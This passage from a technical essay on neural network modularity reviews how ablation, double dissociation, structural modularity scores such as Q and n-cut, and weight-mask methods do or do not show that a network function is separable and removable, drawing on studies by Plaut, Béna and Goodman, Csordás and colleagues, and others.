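The error can also make a module look harmful. Rushing and Nanda describe an attention head in the last layer of a small model. The head raised the logit of the correct word, yet setting its output to zero sometimes raised that logit further. No later attention or fully connected layer could have compensated, so the normalization caused the increase. Brain experiments have a similar problem. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* warns that adding or removing activity can force a brain into a state that might never occur naturally.

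Optimal ablation reduces this kind of damage but complicates the table of accuracy drops. The least harmful constant may differ between function 1 and function 2, so a table with a separate constant for each column would compare two different interventions. A deletion has to use the same value for every input. That value is zero by default, but another constant is often possible because its effect can be added to the biases of the next layer. For a planned deletion, the relevant table is the one that uses the same constant as the deletion.

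### Double dissociation without modules

Neuropsychologists have long debated whether a double dissociation shows that two functions have separate modules. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words better than abstract ones, and a few show the reverse. In *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, David Plaut (1995) reproduced both patterns in a network with no part reserved for either kind of word.

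The network, which Plaut had built earlier with Tim Shallice, pronounced words by way of their meanings. Units for letters fed an intermediate layer, which activated units for features of meaning. Clean-up units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled an approximate meaning towards that of a known word. Concrete words had several times as many features as abstract ones, which gave the clean-up units more information to use, so concrete words came to rely on those units more. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning harmed abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up connections harmed concrete words more. Both kinds of word still used both sets of connections.

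Plaut's result shows that a double dissociation does not rule out that the two functions share the same two parts but depend on them to different degrees. He also found that lesions of the same size in the same place, differing only in which connections he happened to cut, varied enough in their effects to make conclusions from single patients risky.

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater replied to this line of work in *Connectionist Modelling: Implications for Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1995). They argued that double dissociations in networks with no internal division tend to be artefacts of small networks, in which a few units can matter a great deal. Their argument addresses the worry about chance better than it addresses Plaut's main result, since his two kinds of lesion hit parts with different roles. Max Coltheart and Martin Davies defended the method on other grounds in *Inference and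 Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2003). They argued that no pattern of deficits can prove that modules exist, but that no data prove any scientific theory, so the question is whether modules explain the pattern better than the alternatives do.

An ablation test can support the best available explanation of what a component does, but deleting the component needs stronger justification. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the chip of an early games console and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, so a naive reader would report a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording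 called this "grossly misleading", because transistors perform simple operations unrelated to any particular game.

Ablating such a transistor is perfectly specific when measured on three games, but it would probably stop many other games that need the same operation. Fakhar and Hilgetag draw a different lesson, that disabling every part of a system one at a time does not explain the system. They add that a double dissociation has the same weakness, since it consists of two single lesions. If each of the two functions had a backup, both rows of the table would contain only zeros.

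### Selectivity and importance

Structural scores are not the only measurements that researchers have tried to use in place of ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), tested class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class of images with its average on the others:

selectivity = (favourite − others)/(favourite + others)

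A unit that averages 8 on photographs of dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's overall accuracy fell when they ablated the unit. The finding was evidence against the common practice of looking for easily interpretable units and assuming that the network depends on them.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), confirmed that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much its removal lowers overall accuracy. But selectivity did help to predict the damage to individual classes. Removing one unit could badly damage a few classes while barely changing the average, because in a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A score can therefore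 predict specificity without predicting overall importance, so a test of structural scores needs to measure the damage to each function separately.

Compensation is another reason the relation may be weak. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the most important components may be the ones whose loss a network withstands best, in which case a small drop in performance would be a poor measure of importance. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) used combined ablations to measure each unit's contribution over time. They found that a unit's activity need not match its contribution, because later units transform the signal.

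### Controls for a sound test

Without a size-matched random control, almost any effect can be mistaken for specialization. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) split a layer of a robot's control network into ten arbitrary groups of neurons and set each group to zero in turn. The robot's movements shifted in a consistent direction for each group, and the paper interpreted this as clear localization of function. But removing any group that usually pushes an output in one direction will shift that output in the opposite direction. Mean ablation would have kept the constant part of the push, and comparison with other random groups would have shown whether the ten were unusual.

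Random units may also be idle, which makes them a weak comparison. To address this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in the damage caused by removing them, the change in the model's output and their depth in the network. On new prompts, removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads, which ranked above other heads only about 40% of the time.

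Ablating at several strengths, or removing different fractions of the module, matters because accuracy does not fall in proportion to damage. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 1 unit on every question about function 1 and by 5 units on every question about function 2, and that an ablation reduces both leads equally. A reduction of 0.5 leaves every answer right. A reduction of 2 makes every answer about function 1 wrong and none about function 2, for a perfect contrast of 1. A reduction of 6 makes every answer about both functions wrong, for a contrast of 0. An experimenter who tried only the middle strength would report a specialized module where there is none.

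The same example shows why the functions should be equally difficult. One can choose test questions so that random ablations of increasing size reduce accuracy equally on both functions, and only then ablate the module. It also helps to report the change in the lead alongside the drop in accuracy, because in the example the lead would have fallen by the same amount for both functions at every ablation strength.

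The experimenter should choose modules, replacement values and strengths on one set of questions and report the drops on another, because the largest difference among many candidates can be due to luck. If the experimenter measures accuracy on 400 questions per function and the network answers about half correctly, each accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 100 candidate modules with no real specialization will typically show a difference of about 9 points.

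Joint ablations can detect redundancy that single ablations miss. A network divided into 12 modules needs 12 single ablations and 66 ablations of pairs. If ablating two modules together lowers performance much more than the sum of the drops from ablating each alone, one is probably a backup for the other. If three modules each held a copy of the same circuit, none of these 78 tests would reveal it, because at least one copy would always remain. Keeping one module at a time and ablating the other eleven would reveal the copies, since the function would survive in three of the twelve tests, provided that the layers that read the input and produce the output stay in place.

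## Networks whose modular structure is set by the experimenter

Ablations are hard to interpret when nobody knows where a network's modules are or which functions they should divide between them. An experimenter can avoid both problems by deciding in advance which units belong together, how many connections link the groups and what parts the task has. The structural score is then known before training starts, and the experiment shows whether training gives the modules different functions.

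Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman ran an experiment of this kind in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, a 2021 preprint that they revised considerably before *Nature Communications* published it in January 2025.

### A task that needs one shared bit

Their network has two modules, A and B. Each is a small recurrent network, meaning that its units feed their outputs back to one another over several time steps. The modules had 100 units each in the preprint and 25 in the main experiment of the published version. Module A sees an image of one handwritten digit and module B sees another. If both digits are even or both are odd, the right answer is the first digit. Otherwise it is the second. (The paper's formula states the opposite rule, but in the published version the networks learn to answer under both rules.)

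The task has an obvious modular solution in which each module recognizes its own digit and sends the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. That bit is enough for both modules to determine whose digit is the answer. Sending the digit itself would take about 3.3 bits, and the task doesn't require it.

Within a module, every unit connects to every other unit and to itself. Between the modules, the experimenters include a fraction p of the possible connections in each direction. At p = 1 the two modules form one fully connected network, and at the lowest value of p a single connection runs each way.

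### Q as a function of the cross-connections

With n units per module, each module has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run from each module to the other. The total is 2n²(1 + p), so the share that falls inside modules is 1/(1 + p). Each module sends half of all connections and receives half, so if the connections were randomized, a quarter would fall inside A and a quarter inside B. Subtracting this expected half gives

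Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

The n-cut of the same division is 2p/(1 + p), which equals 1 − 2Q, so here the two scores carry the same information.

| p | Cross-connections each way, 100 units | Cross-connections each way, 25 units | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 625 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | about 313 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 63 | 0.409 | 0.182 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 6 | 0.490 | 0.020 |

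For two equal modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5, and it approaches that limit while many connections between the modules remain. At p = 0.1, Q is 82% of its maximum, although 1,000 connections still run each way between modules of 100 units. Removing 900 of those in each direction raises Q by only 0.08, and cutting the remaining 100 to one raises it by another 0.01.

This Q also counts connections regardless of weight, so training cannot change it, even by shrinking every cross-connection to almost nothing. The experiment therefore tests whether separate wiring produces separate functions. It does not test a Q computed from trained weights, such as the one in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), which scores a recurrent network's trained weights and activity correlations separately.

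### Measuring specialization

The 2021 preprint measures how strongly each module is tied to each digit in three ways, all after training on the parity task has finished and the weights are frozen:

- Bottleneck readout: a new output layer, fed through a narrow layer, learns to name one digit from one module's activity. If it succeeds, the module holds information about that digit.
- Weight mask: a learned mask picks out the frozen weights that the network needs to name a given digit.
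- Activity correlation: if a module's activity is more alike for pairs of examples that share the first digit than for pairs in general, the module is responding to the first digit.

The published version keeps the correlation measure and a retrained readout, now called probing, and replaces the weight mask with an ablation measure. To measure ablation, Béna and Goodman train one new readout to identify the digits from the activity of both modules, then mask one module and record how much accuracy drops for each digit.

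Both versions put their three measures on a common scale, though with different formulas. In the published version, let M(m, k) be the measured link between module m and digit k, and let b be its value when there is no link, which for accuracy on ten digits is 0.1. Then

M̄(m, k) = (M(m, k) − b)/(1 − b)

Fₘ = M̄(m, first digit) − M̄(m, second digit)

F = |F_A − F_B|/2

Suppose a probe on module A identifies the first digit with 91% accuracy and the second with 19%, and a probe on module B does the reverse. The rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.1, so F_A is 0.8, F_B is −0.8 and F is 0.8. If both modules held both digits equally well, F would be 0. If A held both digits equally well and B stayed the same, F would be 0.4, so an intermediate score can come from one specialized module and one general one.

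Unlike the contrast, F increases with the size of an effect as well as its selectivity. It reaches 1 only if each module is perfectly linked to its own digit and not linked to the other.

### How much separation it takes

In the preprint, the bottleneck and correlation measures rose only when Q passed about 0.49. By the formula above, p is then about 1%, or roughly 100 cross-connections each way. The weight-mask measure began to rise substantially at a Q of about 0.4, where about 11% of the cross-connections remain. Networks with a Q of 0.35 could have almost no specialization, although a value that high often indicates real modules.

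In the published version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found the same pattern with smaller modules. They report only weak specialization even where Q exceeds 0.4, and all three measures, including the ablation measure, rise steeply as Q approaches its maximum.

Q is still useful for ranking networks within this family, because the network with the higher Q is usually at least as specialized. But a fairly high Q is not enough to infer that the modules have separate functions, because nearly all of the change in function happens in a narrow range at the top of the scale. Plotting specialization against p on a logarithmic axis shows the relation more clearly.

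The networks with the highest scores were also inaccurate. With 25 units per module and the sparsest connections, accuracy was only about 60%, according to the supplement to Béna and Goodman. The right answer is a given module's digit for half of all pairs, and the two digits are equal in a tenth of them, so a network that always reported the same module's digit would be right 50% or 60% of the time, depending on the module. The most specialized networks were thus specialized partly because their modules could barely exchange information, and a module that receives no information about the other digit can only represent its own.

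### Same Q, different specialization

Q depends only on p, so Q stays the same when anything else about the network or its data changes. In the published version, Béna and Goodman varied several of these other factors and found that specialization changed with them.

They varied how often the two digits were equal. The more correlated the digits were, the less the modules specialized. This is partly due to what the probe measures. If the two digits were always equal, a module that received only one could predict both, and F would be 0 even with no cross-connections. Specialization increased when the two modules instead received letters from separate sets.

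Specialization also increased when modules had fewer units or fewer connections between them. When each module had its own input, specialization depended mainly on the absolute number of connections between modules, which Q does not measure. At p = 0.01, modules of 25 units have about 6 connections each way and modules of 100 units have 100, but Q is 0.490 for both.

When both modules received both digits, specialization was much lower and depended mainly on module size. Modules specialized once they were too small to recognize both digits on their own. A narrow five-unit layer before the output also increased specialization.

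Networks with one shared output layer specialized more than networks in which each module had its own. In the second design, the network takes its answer from whichever output layer has the largest single value, and one module often ended up making nearly all the decisions, especially when the cross-connections were dense. That module needs both digits, so it scores as unspecialized. Béna and Goodman point out that one module deciding while the other supplies context is arguably a division of labour, which their measures miss.

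Specialization also changed while the network was running. When densely connected modules began to communicate, specialization dropped at once. It then stayed level if the images were constant, but kept falling if they were noisy and each time step brought new information. When one digit appeared before the other, the module without an image began to represent the digit that the other module could see. Ablating modules at different time steps could therefore give different tables of accuracy drops.

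After the comparison with Q, Béna and Goodman rely mainly on probing. Their findings on correlated digits, resources and timing are therefore about what information a module holds, and are weaker evidence about the effect of removing the module than ablation results would be.

### The ablation that is missing

None of the three measures in the 2021 preprint is a direct ablation. A readout can extract information that the network never uses, and a correlation shows what a module responds to. A weight mask disables weights, but it is trained to preserve the function, so it tests whether the remaining weights are sufficient for that function.

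The published ablation measure comes closer, but it tests a readout that Béna and Goodman trained afterwards to name digits, whereas the network's own output answers the parity question. As they describe it, the ablation hides one module's activity from the readout, but by then the modules may have exchanged information for several time steps. Deleting module A would also stop it from sending anything to B.

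If A were deleted from the start, the network would lose the first digit at any value of Q, because the first image enters only through A. But it is uncertain whether B would still work without its usual messages from A.

One can calculate what ideal modules would show on the original task. Suppose the intact network makes no mistakes and the surviving module always reports its own digit:

| Deleted module | Drop when the first digit is the answer | Drop when the second digit is the answer |
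|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 |

The top-left entry is 80 because two digits of the same parity are equal a fifth of the time, so B is sometimes right by chance. In a network where B makes all the decisions, deleting B could lower accuracy on both kinds of question, and the double dissociation would disappear. Béna and Goodman do not report such a table, a comparison with random groups of units, or a recovery test, so their experiment does not establish whether a module with a high Q is removable.

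### Boundaries that do not match the task

Béna and Goodman gave each module one digit to read, so the wiring already matched the subtasks. Other experimenters have divided networks differently. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues studied linear networks, which have no thresholds, so exact equations can describe how they learn. Each example in their data combined simple features, such as size, shape and colour, with a code unique to that example. Some outputs depended on the features, and others were unique to the example.

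Three two-valued features give eight examples, and a network must be trained on all eight to learn the whole task. The part that maps features to features can be learned from only three suitable examples, so a module that learns just this part can handle examples it wasn't trained on. Three randomly chosen examples are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time.

A network with one shared hidden layer never learned the feature part separately on any dataset of this kind. Giving each type of output its own hidden layer helped only partly, because the feature module still received the unique codes and came to rely on them. The feature module specialized only when each module also received its own type of input. According to Jarvis and colleagues, grouping even some of the unique outputs with the feature outputs restored the behaviour of the unseparated network.

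They then trained convolutional networks on images of three digits in a row. The networks had to name each digit and classify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories, from 0 to 999. In a network with shared layers, the harder whole-number task held back learning to name the digits. In a network split into two streams, the digit stream had close to zero error on training and test images. Both networks generalized badly on the whole-number task.

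Neither stream has a path to the other's outputs, so deleting the whole-number stream could not harm digit naming, regardless of training. But this wiring does not ensure that a stream learns the general rule the experimenter intended, and the linear results suggest that a slightly misplaced boundary is enough to prevent it.

*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) uses modules that are separate networks with no weights between them, but all receive the same input. The data follow a set of rules. In the simplest version, each example consists of two numbers and a label that selects a rule. Each rule multiplies the two numbers by its own coefficients and adds the results. There is one module per rule, and the system's output is the sum of the modules' outputs, each multiplied by an activation probability.

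Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | What sets the activation probabilities |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | nothing: one large network does everything |
| Modular | each module's own confidence, from the numbers and the label |
| Modular-op | a learned function of the label alone |
| GT-Modular | the label itself, with one module assigned to each rule |

The modular systems beat the monolithic one by a small margin, and the system with the correct assignment built in did best. Specialization brought a large advantage only when there were many rules. Systems that had to learn the assignment often failed to find it. Some collapsed, meaning one module was never active while another covered two rules. He (2022) notes in a report on the paper that the design using only the label generally collapsed less.

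After collapse, deleting a module with an activation probability of zero has no effect, while deleting the module that covers two rules removes both. The two modules are equally separate in the wiring, so a structural score based on the weights between them would rate both as perfectly modular.

Training sometimes divides functions neatly between parts of a network without anyone assigning them. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) examines image classifiers with branches, which are parallel groups of layers that cannot exchange signals until they rejoin. AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, has two branches in its first layers because its designers split it across two graphics processors. One branch learned to detect black-and-white edges and stripes, and the other colours. The same division appeared when researchers retrained the network, trained other architectures or used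 a different set of photographs.

In InceptionV1, another image classifier, Voss and colleagues found all 30 of one layer's curve-related detectors in a single branch, which held 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If the detectors were scattered at random, the probability of this would be below 1 in 10²⁰. The branch has larger filters than its neighbours, which might explain the grouping regardless of branching. But the branch with the same filter size in the previous layer held no curve detectors and specialized in telling colour from black and white.

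Branching may also have exposed a division that forms without it. In a version of InceptionV1 whose first two layers had no branches, the main pattern in the absolute weights between those layers still separated colour detectors from black-and-white ones.

Voss and colleagues identified feature detectors from the images that strongly activate them, then counted where the detectors lay. Their results are good evidence that boundaries and function can line up without supervision, at least for kinds of visual feature. However, they did not ablate any branch. A curve detector probably serves many classes of object, so deleting the curve branch might damage a wide range of classifications. A branch can therefore specialize in a kind of feature without performing a function that can be removed separately.

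*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that penalizing the number of connections during training can produce functional modules in networks with no preset boundaries. The paper does not repeat Béna and Goodman's experiment, but its result fits their finding that scarce connections encourage specialization.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that training with all modules active creates specialized modules that depend on one another, while training with only a few active at a time forces each module to work on its own. On photographs from 100 classes, a network using a single module per image was only about one percentage point less accurate than an ordinary network. Interdependent modules could look specialized on every measure in this section except a full ablation, yet deleting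 one could disable the others.

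## Known subtasks traced with weight masks

An experimenter can define only the subtasks, train an ordinary network on the whole task, and then search for the weights that each subtask uses. This avoids drawing boundaries inside the network in advance, which the experimenter may put in the wrong place. One could then check a structural modularity score against this functional grouping of the weights.

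### Training a mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular*, search with weight masks, the technique that also supplied one of the measures in the preprint of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Choose examples of one function, for instance only the additions if the network both adds and multiplies.
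3. Give every weight a number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight at σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9.
4. Keep or delete each weight at random with its probability, and run what remains on the chosen examples.
5. Adjust the numbers l, but never the weights, to reduce the network's errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the l. Repeat steps 4 and 5 thousands of times.
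6. Keep the weights whose probability has ended above 0.5 and delete the rest.

Step 5 has a technical obstacle. Keeping or deleting is all-or-nothing, so a tiny change in l usually changes nothing and gives training no direction to move in. Csordás and colleagues therefore draw two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each weight, U₁ and U₂, and compute

s = σ(l − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂))

The network uses s rounded to 0 or 1, but training computes its updates as if the network had used s itself. The rounded value is 1 with the intended probability, because s exceeds 0.5 exactly when U₁ > U₂^(eˡ), which happens with probability 1 − 1/(eˡ + 1) = σ(l). The starting value of l is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9. A mask of fractions would be easier to train, but it could rescale the weights and so build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

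The penalty pushes every l down equally, so a weight survives only if deleting it would cause errors on the chosen examples. To set the penalty's strength, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the whole task, increase the penalty until accuracy starts to fall, and then ease it slightly. The remaining weights form a small set that is sufficient for the function. If the network holds two copies of a circuit, the penalty can remove one without causing errors.

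Inverting the mask tests whether the weights it kept are necessary. The inverted mask deletes those weights and keeps the rest, which is a zero ablation of a module made of weights. If the module serves only function 1, function 1 should fail and function 2 should survive. The result is clear only when the two functions share no weights, because deleting shared weights damages both functions.

A yes-or-no mask can still create a function that was not there, since masks can produce non-trivial performance even in networks with random weights. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by applying masks to only the early or only the late layers of several trained networks. If a mask had changed what its layers compute, the untouched layers should have stopped working with them, but accuracy usually fell only a little. The exception was an oversized feedforward network, in which signals pass once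 from input to output. The masks were also stable, as two masks trained separately for the same pair of image classes shared 93% of the weights that either one kept.

### Modules that no grouping of units contains

Csordás and colleagues chose to mask weights because they think that units are the wrong building blocks. A unit can simply carry signals for several functions, while the weights attached to it do the computing. Their example is the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves its memory. The input and the stored state can both operate the same gate, but through different weights.

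Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, one hidden ReLU unit and one output, with all weights equal to 1. On each example, one input is positive and the other is 0. Function 1 is to report x₁ and function 2 is to report x₂. Deleting the weight from x₁ destroys function 1 and leaves function 2 working perfectly, and deleting the weight from x₂ does the reverse. Ablating the hidden unit destroys both. The graph scores are also poor, since the best division of the four nodes into two modules has an n-cut of 1.2 and every such division has a negative Q.

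The example shows that clustering units can miss modules that a weight mask finds, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Training a mask also requires examples of the function, while a structural score can be computed without them.

### Two operations, and one operation twice

In the first arithmetic task, a network added or multiplied two-digit numbers modulo 100, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. Both operations used the same input and output units. In the second task, called double addition, the network received four numbers and had to add the first two and the last two separately. Each pair had its own input and output units, but one adder could in principle have served both pairs because the operation was the same.

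Csordás and colleagues trained feedforward networks and LSTMs to almost perfect accuracy on each task, found a mask for each function, and then inverted it. Chance is 1%, and the contrast is the one defined earlier, computed here from their averages over ten runs:

| Task and network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on function 1 (%) | Accuracy on function 2 (%) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double addition, feedforward | pair 1 | 20 | 94 | 0.86 |
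| Double addition, feedforward | pair 2 | 92 | 21 | 0.82 |
| Double addition, LSTM | pair 1 | 2 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Double addition, LSTM | pair 2 | 99 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Add or multiply, feedforward | addition | 13 | 69 | 0.47 |
| Add or multiply, feedforward | multiplication | 20 | 17 | 0.02 |
| Add or multiply, LSTM | addition | 2 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Add or multiply, LSTM | multiplication | 1 | 2 | about 0 |

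(Function 1 is pair 1 or addition, and function 2 is pair 2 or multiplication.)

The double-addition task shows a clear double dissociation in both kinds of network, but the add-and-multiply task does not. Deleting the masked weights showed that addition and multiplication depended largely on the same weights, most of them in the first and last layers. Testing only sufficiency would have suggested two specialized modules, because the addition mask, when kept, scored 100% on addition and almost nothing on multiplication, and the multiplication mask did the reverse.

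The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. Csordás and colleagues measure overlap as the number of weights that both masks keep divided by the number that either keeps. Even if multiplication had used every weight that addition used, the overlap would have been only 1/3.8, or about 0.26, so a low value partly reflects the difference in size. They also divide the number of shared weights by the number in the smaller mask, which gives 1 when one mask contains the other.

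Results from both tasks suggest that separation depended more on where signals enter and leave the network than on what it computes with them. Two different operations became entangled when they shared inputs and outputs, while two identical operations with separate inputs and outputs stayed apart. To check that the method can detect sharing in the hidden layers, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights from one pair to the other. This made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers, and the masks then overlapped almost perfectly there.

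Part of the separation in double addition is trivial, because a weight attached to one of pair 1's input units cannot help add pair 2. So they also inverted the mask only in the hidden layers, and in the first and last layers kept the weights selected by a mask for the whole task. Deleting pair 1's hidden weights left accuracy at 7% on pair 1 and 62% on pair 2 in the feedforward network, and at 16% and 97% in the LSTM. The hidden layers therefore contain separate adders, though in the feedforward network the deletion now considerably reduced accuracy on pair 2 as well.

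Csordás and colleagues then left the first and last layers intact and again deleted one pair's hidden weights. Both pairs scored about 90%, including the one whose weights were missing. The mask had therefore found a set of hidden weights that was sufficient for addition but not necessary. They suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks, each able to add by itself, but say the cause is unclear. The low accuracies in the table are weaker evidence that a function has been deleted than they appear to be, because they depended partly on cutting weights in the first and last layers, and retraining might need to repair only those.

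Networks also reused little computation in a harder test. Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, so the network could have learned each new task by relearning only its first layer. Instead, it used mostly new weights until it ran out of them. How many weights two functions share therefore depends on spare capacity as well as on the functions. Sharing also changed with network size in the task with addition and multiplication.

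A mask also depends on the examples used to train it. In another experiment, networks learned school mathematics problems of all difficulties, such as sorting numbers or differentiating polynomials. Masks trained only on the easy problems did worse on the hard ones, although the same rules applied to both. An engineer who used easy questions to find and delete the weights for differentiation could leave behind weights that the network needs only for hard questions.

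### Weights that one image class needs

Csordás and colleagues reversed the method for photographs. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained a mask on nine of the classes. The mask removes the weights those nine don't need, including any that only the tenth class needs. To avoid simply cutting off the tenth class's output, they fixed the last layer's mask to one trained on all ten classes.

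In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class dropped by 40 to 60%, depending on the class. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the drop was almost 100% for some classes and small for others. When the missing class was airplanes, the network misclassified many of them as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Deleting the weights specific to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa.

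These deletions cause specific damage in a network that nobody designed to have modules. But training a mask without any airplanes rewards deleting whatever makes other pictures look like airplanes. Some of the drop may therefore be a bias against answering "airplane", which retraining could reverse quickly if the features for recognizing airplanes are still there. The control mask for all ten classes shows that masking itself does little harm, but it doesn't show what deleting an equal number of random weights would do.

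Training conditions changed the result too. Without dropout, the small network's classes lost considerably less when their exclusive weights disappeared.

### Subroutines of a single task

Addition and multiplication are separate tasks that share one network, but Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for parts of a single task. Each network was given four images and had to find the odd one out. In one version, three images showed a shape inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by matching each image to a stored template of the whole arrangement.

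After training a network to near-perfect accuracy, they trained a mask for each of the two checks, using a different masking algorithm from the one above but the same logic. They then tested the masked network, and the network with the mask inverted, on two sets of puzzles. In the first, one shape in the odd image touched the other but was not inside it, so only the "inside" check could identify the odd image. In the second, it was inside the other but not touching it. If the checks are separate, keeping the weights for "inside" should give higher accuracy on the first set, and deleting them should give higher accuracy on the second.

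This pattern appeared in most of the networks, including two ResNet image classifiers and a small version of the language model BERT. In the language puzzles, three sentences had a singular subject with a singular verb, and the fourth did not. In some networks both checks were clearly separate, and in one of these the masks for the same check overlapped heavily while those for different checks overlapped little. In networks that had to check the number of shapes and whether they touched, the "touching" check occupied a small separate subnetwork, but the "number" check was spread more widely.

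Lepori and colleagues ran the same procedure on randomly initialized networks. Three of their results, including the one for "number", did not differ significantly from this control. A mask can evidently make an untrained network look somewhat specialized, so results are hard to interpret without this control.

Their main measure is the difference between two accuracies, which, like the contrast, doesn't show how much damage a deletion does. Chance accuracy is 25%. A deletion that left 30% accuracy on the target puzzles and 50% on the others would give the same difference as one that left 75% and 95%, but only the second would leave a useful network.

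They also trained without dropout, reasoning that it makes a network more robust to losing a subnetwork. Csordás and colleagues found that dropout made their classifier depend more on weights exclusive to one class. Both can be true, since losing a random subnetwork is different from losing class-specific weights, but they mean that results from networks trained with and without dropout aren't directly comparable. Pretrained BERT models formed separate subnetworks more reliably than models trained from scratch, but pretraining the image classifiers brought no such benefit.

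### Sparsity and a score made from ablations

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* studies what makes functions separate within a network. Its main network receives two numbers, a and b, as seven binary digits each, and computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once, keeping the last seven binary digits of each result. It has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units, and its only built-in division is a separate block of outputs for each result. Training adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them towards zero.

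Instead of training a mask, the method sets each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero in turn and records how much each rule's outputs change. The quarter of the weights in each layer that matter most to a rule form its module. The score M then describes how far each weight's importance is concentrated on one rule. Let pᵣ be the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule r, counting only rules whose module contains the weight. With five rules,

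z = (Σᵣ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

and M is the average of z over the weights, with more important weights counting for more. A weight that serves one rule has z = 1, one that serves two rules equally has 0.375, and one that serves all five equally has 0.

For the weights entering the third hidden layer, the median M after training was 0.277 without the penalty, 0.883 at penalty strength 5, and 0.874 at strength 10. Weights entering the first layer stayed much less specialized. These medians come from an estimate that saves computation by using the slope of the output to predict how much deleting each weight would change it. The penalty also raised M in the second and third layers when the weights were set to zero individually. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without pushing them all the way to zero, produced larger modules and a lower M in the deeper layers.

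M is one number per layer, like a structural score, but computing it requires ablating the network. A high M therefore cannot be evidence that structure predicts the effect of ablation. M can also overestimate modularity, because a weight that is in the top quarter for one rule and just below it for the other four gets z = 1, even though it may affect all five.

The main test keeps one module and sets every other weight to zero. Each module preserved most of the accuracy on its own rule and less on the others. A second test feeds the output of the addition module into the multiplication module to compute a(a + b) without retraining. At strengths 5 and 10, the connected modules matched or outperformed the full network on that rule. This is unusually strong evidence that a module is sufficient for its function.

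The paper provides little evidence about whether the modules are necessary. It did not delete them as groups, and its single-weight ablations can miss redundant weights, as it acknowledges. Some weights in the early layers serve several rules, so deleting one rule's module would probably harm performance on the others. Accuracy is the share of correct binary digits, so random guessing scores about 50%. If the full network scored 90% on a rule, a network that had lost that rule completely would still keep about 56% of the original accuracy. The paper also selected and tested the modules on the same examples, which may inflate the results.

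### Faces and objects

Networks trained on photographs show some of the clearest separation between tasks. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks to recognize faces, objects or both. Networks trained on one task did poorly on the other, so the two tasks need different features. Networks trained on both did well on both and developed separate systems for faces and objects. Ablations strengthen this finding because they test whether the network uses a part for one task, not just whether that part responds to faces.

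The division was incomplete. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, face recognition used general visual machinery in its early steps and components dedicated to faces in its final stages. That matches the pattern in the arithmetic networks, where weights near the input served more rules than deeper ones. It suggests leaving the early layers intact when deleting a function. An engineer could delete the late, face-specific components, but the remaining layers would still do much of the processing that a face recognizer needs, which could make the function easier to relearn.

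The degree of separation also depended on which tasks the networks learned. A talk abstract on World Wide, a site that lists research talks, reports less segregation when networks learned food or cars alongside objects. *A tale of two lexica* cites similar findings of specialization in recurrent networks trained on 20 cognitive tasks.

### What each testbed can test

The experiments differ in which part of the definition of a removable function they address:

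| Testbed | Sufficiency | Necessity | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
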